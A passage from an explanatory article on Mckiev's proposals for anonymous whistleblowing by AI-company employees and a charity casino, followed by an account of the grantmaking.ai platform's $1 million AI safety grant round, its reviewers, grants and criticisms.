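A second proposal was meant for employees who see something dangerous at an AI company. An anonymous warning is easy to dismiss because anyone could have written it, but an employee who signs one may lose their job. *Mckiev's Shortform* proposed solving this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

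In the proposed scheme, every employee has a pair of cryptographic keys, such as those behind an Ethereum wallet. Employees keep their private keys secret, and the company publishes a list of everyone's public keys. To send a warning, an employee uses their private key to prove that it matches one of the public keys on the list. Readers can check the proof to confirm that somebody on the list wrote the message, but they can't tell who.

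The proof does not show whether the warning is true. Mckiev wrote that the employee could be "100% sure" of staying anonymous, which overstates the protection. If only three people attended a meeting, a message about it narrows the search to those three, even if the cryptography works. One commenter pointed out that an employer may hold plenty of other data that could identify the writer, and suggested adding differential privacy, a technique that limits what data reveals about any one person.

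Others pointed to ring signatures, an existing way to sign on behalf of a group without showing which member signed. Mckiev recommended Sismo, an open-source project with working code, but doubted that anyone would adopt the system without an interested organisation behind it, "since key management remains painful if done safely". Employees would have to keep their private keys safe for years on the small chance of needing them. An employee who lost their key couldn't send a warning, and anyone who stole it could send false ones. When Mckiev asked whether any group wanted such a system, the commenter answered "No." The plan also requires the company to publish the list, and a company with something to hide has good reason to refuse.

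A later proposal, *Whistleblowing Twitter Bot*, largely avoids both problems by using email. A company's mail server automatically adds a digital signature to the messages it sends. An employee can prove that a signed work email came from the company's domain while hiding their own address. The company doesn't have to cooperate, and the employee has no new keys to look after. The tool must check more than the signature, because customers and friends also receive signed emails from the company.

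Similar tools already existed, but hardly anyone used them. Mckiev feared that in a crisis, a potential whistleblower would either not know about them or not trust them. He proposed getting people used to the tool through everyday gossip about dramas such as Sam Altman's brief firing from OpenAI. Each interesting company would have a Twitter bot through which only its staff could post. Most people would use a convenient website, while those risking their jobs could run the software on their own computers and post through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

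A reader asked whether an employer could catch someone by watching for messages between their work account and the tool. Mckiev replied that the proof could be made offline from an old email, so there would be no new messages to find. Moderation was a harder problem, because somebody could post abuse to get a bot banned. Mckiev planned to remove such posts from Twitter and link to a separate site where everything stayed visible. Another reader suggested leaving moderation to a language model. A third said it would be absurd for an OpenAI model to block a warning about OpenAI, and preferred an open model that the operators ran themselves. Mckiev offered to unblock posts by hand and to keep an uncensored log on a blockchain. But blockchain entries are hard to delete, so false accusations and leaked trade secrets would stay there too.

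Mckiev admitted that false accusations were a drawback and hoped the benefits would outweigh it. One person could also pose as several employees who agreed with each other. Mckiev deliberately gave people no way to prove they had not posted, because a boss could otherwise demand that proof from everyone and treat a refusal as a confession.

The biggest obstacle was probably adoption. One commenter said the tool would help only in proportion to the share of AI researchers who knew about it, and would have been more valuable two to four years earlier. Another doubted that separate bots for each company would find enough followers and recommended one bot for the whole industry. There is no public evidence that Mckiev built it.

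### A casino for money already given to charity

Mckiev also proposed a casino in which nobody can win money for themselves. Players would first donate money to a donor-advised fund and then gamble with it. If two players each put in $100 and bet it all on one hand, the winner would choose which charity gets the $200. Mckiev believed that this design could operate legally in every US state, compared with eight for regular casinos.

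*Donation Game App* proposes a game in which players buy tokens, win them from each other and can only give them away. Effective altruists had already tried something similar with donor lotteries, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides who recommends where the money goes. A site called Spin for Good had also tried the idea, with slots and blackjack tournaments whose winners chose a charity. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Online Gambling Site Aims to Make Charities the Winners*, about 1,000 players had donated some $3,000 through the site, an average of about $3 each.

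Ozzie Gooen, a researcher active on the EA Forum, objected strongly to charity casinos. Gambling usually harms the people who do it, and Gooen saw no reason to choose that business when others, such as insurance, could be useful in themselves. Competition would push even well-meaning owners to seek out the heaviest gamblers, since rivals who did so would have more money for advertising. Owners would also find it convenient to play down the harm, and charities that depended on them might do the same. Gooen thought some of this self-deception had occurred in effective altruism with FTX, and expected charity casinos to bring terrible publicity.

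Mckiev agreed that casinos were "an evil business" but said the proposal was really a charity that offered games. Mckiev thought ordinary casinos do most of their damage to people who have lost more than they can afford and keep playing to win it back. Under the proposal, the money is gone as soon as the player donates it, so there is nothing to win back. Mckiev found it hard to imagine anyone ruining themselves because they were upset that their donation had gone to the wrong charity.

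This answers the worry about chasing losses well, but it doesn't address every kind of compulsive gambling. Some people spend large sums on casino apps that never pay out cash, apparently because they enjoy playing or can't stop. In Mckiev's casino, a player who ran out of chips would have to donate again to continue.

Brad West, who promotes businesses that give their profits to charity, preferred an ordinary casino with a charitable owner. He argued that people would gamble the same amount anyway, so some of their losses might as well do good. Another commenter didn't believe the total would stay the same, because a new casino has to attract customers and this one would give people a fresh reason to play. Mckiev had considered West's version first and dropped it, partly because every winner would in effect be taking money from a charity.

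The commenter's point about attracting customers also applies to Mckiev's version, and Mckiev accepted it. Mckiev wrote that the "ickiest part" of the plan was that its operator would want people to donate, and therefore gamble, more than they had intended. For that reason Mckiev gave up on a physical casino, which would have high running costs, and thought an online one would need less money to stay open. Lower costs would reduce the pressure on the operator, but an operator trying to raise as much as possible for charity would still gain from every extra bet.

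## The grantmaking.ai platform and its one-million-dollar round

Before grantmaking.ai existed, the forum user Mckiev, who is very likely Makiievskyi, apparently suggested two ways to help donors decide which projects to fund, though the comments are undated. Both ideas resemble parts of the platform, but nobody on its team is known to have said that they inspired it.

### Endorsed waiting lists and Elo ratings

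The first suggestion was for the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety. Mckiev asked it to publish the applications it would have funded with more money, ideally with its evaluators' scores, so that other donors could fund them directly. Manifund and another scheme, the Nonlinear Network, already gathered applications, but Mckiev thought evaluating them was still hard. A public endorsement from the fund would have been a strong signal. Mckiev also thought the fund could easily hire someone to talk to donors, but not another evaluator.

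The second suggestion would make evaluation quicker. Reviewers often struggle to say how much a project reduces "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Mckiev proposed repeatedly asking them which of two projects is better, which takes much less time, and turning the answers into Elo ratings. Chess players use these ratings to rank each other from the results of their games. For projects A and B with ratings *R*, the method first predicts how likely A is to be preferred, then corrects A's rating once the answer is in:

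$$P_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K(S - P_A)$$

*S* is 1 if the reviewer prefers A and 0 if not, and *K* sets how far one answer can move a rating. If A is rated 1,500, B is rated 1,600 and *K* is 32, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is 0.36. If the reviewer prefers A, A gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and B loses the same amount, leaving them at about 1,520 and 1,580. If the reviewer prefers B, as expected, B gains only about 12 points and A loses the same amount. Apart from the scale, the prediction formula is the one Makiievskyi's team had used at AI Safety Camp to train reward models on pairs of snippets.

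An Elo rating ranks projects by reviewers' preferences but doesn't measure whether even the best one is worth its cost. A funder could partly fix this by adding a familiar option to the comparisons, such as a gift of the same size to an established charity, and rejecting anything that ranked below it. Grantmaking.ai relies on written comments, endorsements and named reviewers, and there is no sign that it uses Elo ratings.

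### The problem and the team

Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, announced the platform on 24 April, two months before the grant round opened. Brooks expected billions of dollars to flow into AI safety, much of it from employees of AI companies whose shares had become valuable. A new donor with, say, $500,000 to give would run into four problems:

- Most opportunities are hard to find without contacts, because people discuss them in private emails and chat groups.
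- Each funder has to research the same projects from scratch.
- Information goes out of date, so a donor can't tell whether a project still needs money without writing to it.
- Experienced grantmakers share their real opinions in private, where new donors never hear them.

Applicants have a similar problem, because they fill in slightly different forms for several funders and answer the same questions in separate email threads. Brooks thought the established funders were well suited to large grants and to people they already knew, which left out many independent researchers and young projects.

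The team's answer was a public database with a profile for every organisation, researcher and project in the field. Brooks compared it to a combination of Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors, and GiveWell, which recommends charities. The team would create the first profiles from public sources. The people and organisations profiled could then take over their pages and add how much money they had left and how much they needed. Reviewers would publish their favourites and explain their choices. Brooks hoped that AI agents would eventually keep the profiles current and sort applications, and that people who wrote good reviews would earn their own budgets.

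In April, Brooks described the project's funder only as the "Anchor Funder", an experienced individual donor who also handled strategy. By the launch on 29 June, Brooks had named Makiievskyi as the funder of the round. Brooks, who runs a software company, led the product and engineering work. Melissa Samworth, a designer who had worked on AISafety.com, designed the platform. Austin Chen of Manifund advised them.

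### From application to payment

Applicants created a project page, stated how much they needed and submitted a short application. Most of the application was public, but they could keep some sensitive details private. They didn't need to belong to a registered organisation, and they could ask for money to change careers if their earlier work justified it. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $50,000. Applications submitted by 13 July would get a priority review, and the team would consider late ones while money remained. It aimed to make all its decisions by 28 July.

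Members of the public could comment on and endorse applications. Brooks set aside $100,000 of the $1 million as regranting budgets for the best commenters, who could award the money to projects they chose. This was an easy way to look for new grantmakers, since the team could read how people reasoned before trusting them with money.

Three reviewers assessed the applications. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research consultancy Arb Research, wanted critiques, tests of AI models and "weird maybe-cool ideas". Ryan Kidd runs MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. The third was Marcus Abramovitch, the trader and poker player. Manifund then paid the successful applicants, who had to publish a short progress update every quarter. While the round was open, Manifund required them to report any other funding they received, so that two funders wouldn't unknowingly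 pay for the same work.

The team fixed problems quickly. On the morning of 6 July, commenter Robi Rahman asked how to submit a second application without opening a second account, and Brooks added the feature that day.

Another commenter, who did AI safety work as a volunteer alongside a full-time job, said a $5,000 grant would be useless to them, but they would leave the job if funders together pledged enough to live on. They wanted pledges that took effect only once the total was high enough. Brooks told them to work out the least they needed, for example $30,000 for six months, and apply for that. This works if one funder can pay the whole amount, but if several are needed, each may wait for the others. Mckiev acknowledged that the platform had no explicit way to coordinate them.

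Lightcone Commons, a newer platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, has tried to solve that part of the problem. It lets funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one funder is giving $2 million and another $1 million, they pay $20,000 and $10,000 towards a $30,000 project. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants and listed grantmaking.ai among the places where it looks for applications. Projects in the grantmaking.ai database may therefore receive money from donors who never visit it.

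### Where the first million went

Manifund received the round's $1 million in two July deposits, of $285,000 and $715,000. The first grant went out around 17 July, less than three weeks after the launch. That is fast for philanthropy, where an average application takes more than six months, according to Lightcone Commons.

By 5 August, according to Manifund, the round stood as follows:

| Status | Grants | Amount |
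|---|---|---|
| Paid | 18 | $557,800 |
| Offered but not yet paid | 8 | $239,650 |
| Uncommitted | – | $202,550 |
| Total | 26 | $1,000,000 |

Only seven of the 18 grants had been paid by about 28 July, the target date for decisions. The delay may be smaller than it looks, because some grants were paid several days after the reviewer recommended them. If the commenters' $100,000 was still unspent, the reviewers had about $102,550 left to award.

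The average paid grant was about $31,000. Seven of the 26 grants and offers were for the $50,000 maximum, and none was for less than $10,000. So the round did little for people who needed only a plane ticket or some computing time, two of the uses Brooks had suggested in April.

One $50,000 grant paid for a postdoctoral researcher to work on verification protocols for the training of frontier AI, which would help outsiders check what developers are doing. Another $50,000 went to work on "token taxes", proposed taxes on AI use meant to keep AI from concentrating power in a few hands. AI safety organisers in Argentina received $27,000, and a project that files freedom of information requests about catastrophic AI risks received $20,000. Two of the pending offers, of $50,000 each, were for preventing the misuse of synthetic DNA.

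Judging by the grants' titles, about half of the money paid was for technical research. Makiievskyi's personal donations had mostly gone to other kinds of work, so the reviewers' choices differed a lot from his own. Leech seems to have had the most influence early on. According to comments on Manifund, Leech recommended the first five grants and a later one, together worth $223,000, or 40 per cent of everything paid by 5 August. Most of the other paid grants have no comment naming a reviewer, so Kidd and Abramovitch may have recommended many of them.

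In April, Brooks had planned to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. At the August average, that would pay for more than 30 projects a month. There is no known report of the round's final results or announcement of a second round. The first quarterly updates, due in the autumn, would be the earliest evidence of what the grants achieved, but none is known.

### Public criticism, popularity and anchoring

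Chris Leong, the AI Safety Camp alumnus who had wanted stricter selection there, asked under the April post how carefully the team had studied the possible harms of giving everyone in the field a public profile. Brooks did not point to any such study but listed several risks. Clearer information about the field could also help its opponents, bad reviews could steer money towards harmful projects, and public criticism could hurt people. Applicants might learn to please the crowd instead of doing good work. Brooks thought all of this was "manageable with effort and iteration".

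Brooks promised to leave out anyone who didn't want a profile. This protects organisations that already have donors, but a small project that needs money has less of a choice, because staying off the platform means giving up the chance of a grant. For hostile comments, Brooks considered using an AI moderator or showing them only to verified funders, but had not settled on either. The worry about popularity contests was less serious in the first round, since three named reviewers chose most of the grants and used the comments only as information.

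In April, Brooks promised that all applications and reviews would be public, but by June the team had retreated a little. At the launch, applications and reviews were "mostly public", and funders could ask for access to private comments from reviewers and other funders. This is a sensible compromise, because people are franker about a weak application when the applicant can't read the review. But some of the expert opinion Brooks wanted to make public remains private, and a donor still has to contact the team to see it.

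Ethan Cole, a commenter on the launch post, worried that reviewers might anchor on the earliest comments or favour well-known names. Cole suggested collecting their views privately, letting them read the discussion, and then recording how their views changed. Brooks agreed and said the team had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from each other but had decided against it for this round. This was a missed opportunity, because Cole's method would have taken little effort with only three reviewers and would have shown whether public discussion improved their decisions or just made them more alike.

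### Makiievskyi's definition of existential risk

Mckiev's definition of existential risk includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship in which everyone survives. This helps explain why a round about existential risk could pay for work on taxes and the concentration of power.

In the same reply to the question about resilience, Mckiev said he couldn't think of a way to become more resilient to a catastrophe that didn't also reduce existential risk. Rahman replied that the question was about two ways to reach the same goal, one that makes a catastrophe less likely and one that makes humanity more likely to survive it.

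A funder can reduce existential risk by making a catastrophe less likely or by making it less likely to be permanent. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a 20 per cent chance of being permanent if it does, the existential risk is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. Halving either number brings it down to 1 per cent. Resilience therefore belongs in the round by Mckiev's definition, but a funder still has to compare the two routes, because one may be much cheaper. Mckiev's claim doesn't hold for disasters from which humanity would certainly recover, since preparing for them can save many lives without reducing existential risk.

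### Whether money or good applications were scarcer

Mckiev told the volunteer researcher on 6 July that somebody would probably fund a good application in full, because there seemed to be an excess of funding and "not enough great applicants". Mckiev had earlier addressed the opposite problem in comments to the Long-Term Future Fund, looking for ways to rescue good projects that the fund couldn't afford.

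Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, had a similar impression. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to give about $1 billion to AI projects in 2026 from their main backer alone, but had not received good applications for many of the gaps they considered critical. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion.

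But the same staff also said they had closed an open call for proposals because they didn't have enough people to run it while they searched for founders themselves. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. If they had $1 billion a year to give away, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. At grantmaking.ai's average of $31,000, that would mean more than 500 grants a year per person, so big funders unsurprisingly prefer big grants. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a $10 million call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered mostly grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

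Brooks had made a similar point in April, writing that the field's biggest bottleneck was the capacity of its grantmakers, which differs slightly from what Mckiev said in July. If great applicants are rare, the field needs to train or recruit more of them, but if they exist and nobody has time to recognise them, it needs more reviewers or a platform like grantmaking.ai. A donor with money left over can't easily tell which is the case.

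There is also evidence that many small projects still lacked money. AI Safety Camp's latest appeal had depended on Makiievskyi's own gift in early 2026. In 2025, ACX Grants had funded only 42 of 654 applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) attributed some rejections of promising ideas to a lack of money and others to a lack of time to evaluate them. That programme covers many causes besides AI, so its figures are only a rough guide. Mckiev was probably right about outstanding applicants whose work a funder could recognise quickly, but too optimistic about everyone else. A better test would be how many applications grantmaking.ai's round received and how many good ones it had to turn down, but neither figure is public.

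The balance could also change quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic had done so by late November. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies instead lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. Chen suspects that several of the field's main donors, as well as the companies' employees, have much of their wealth tied to AI. In such a crash, many of them would have less to give at the same time, and small projects would again depend on donors whose money came from elsewhere.
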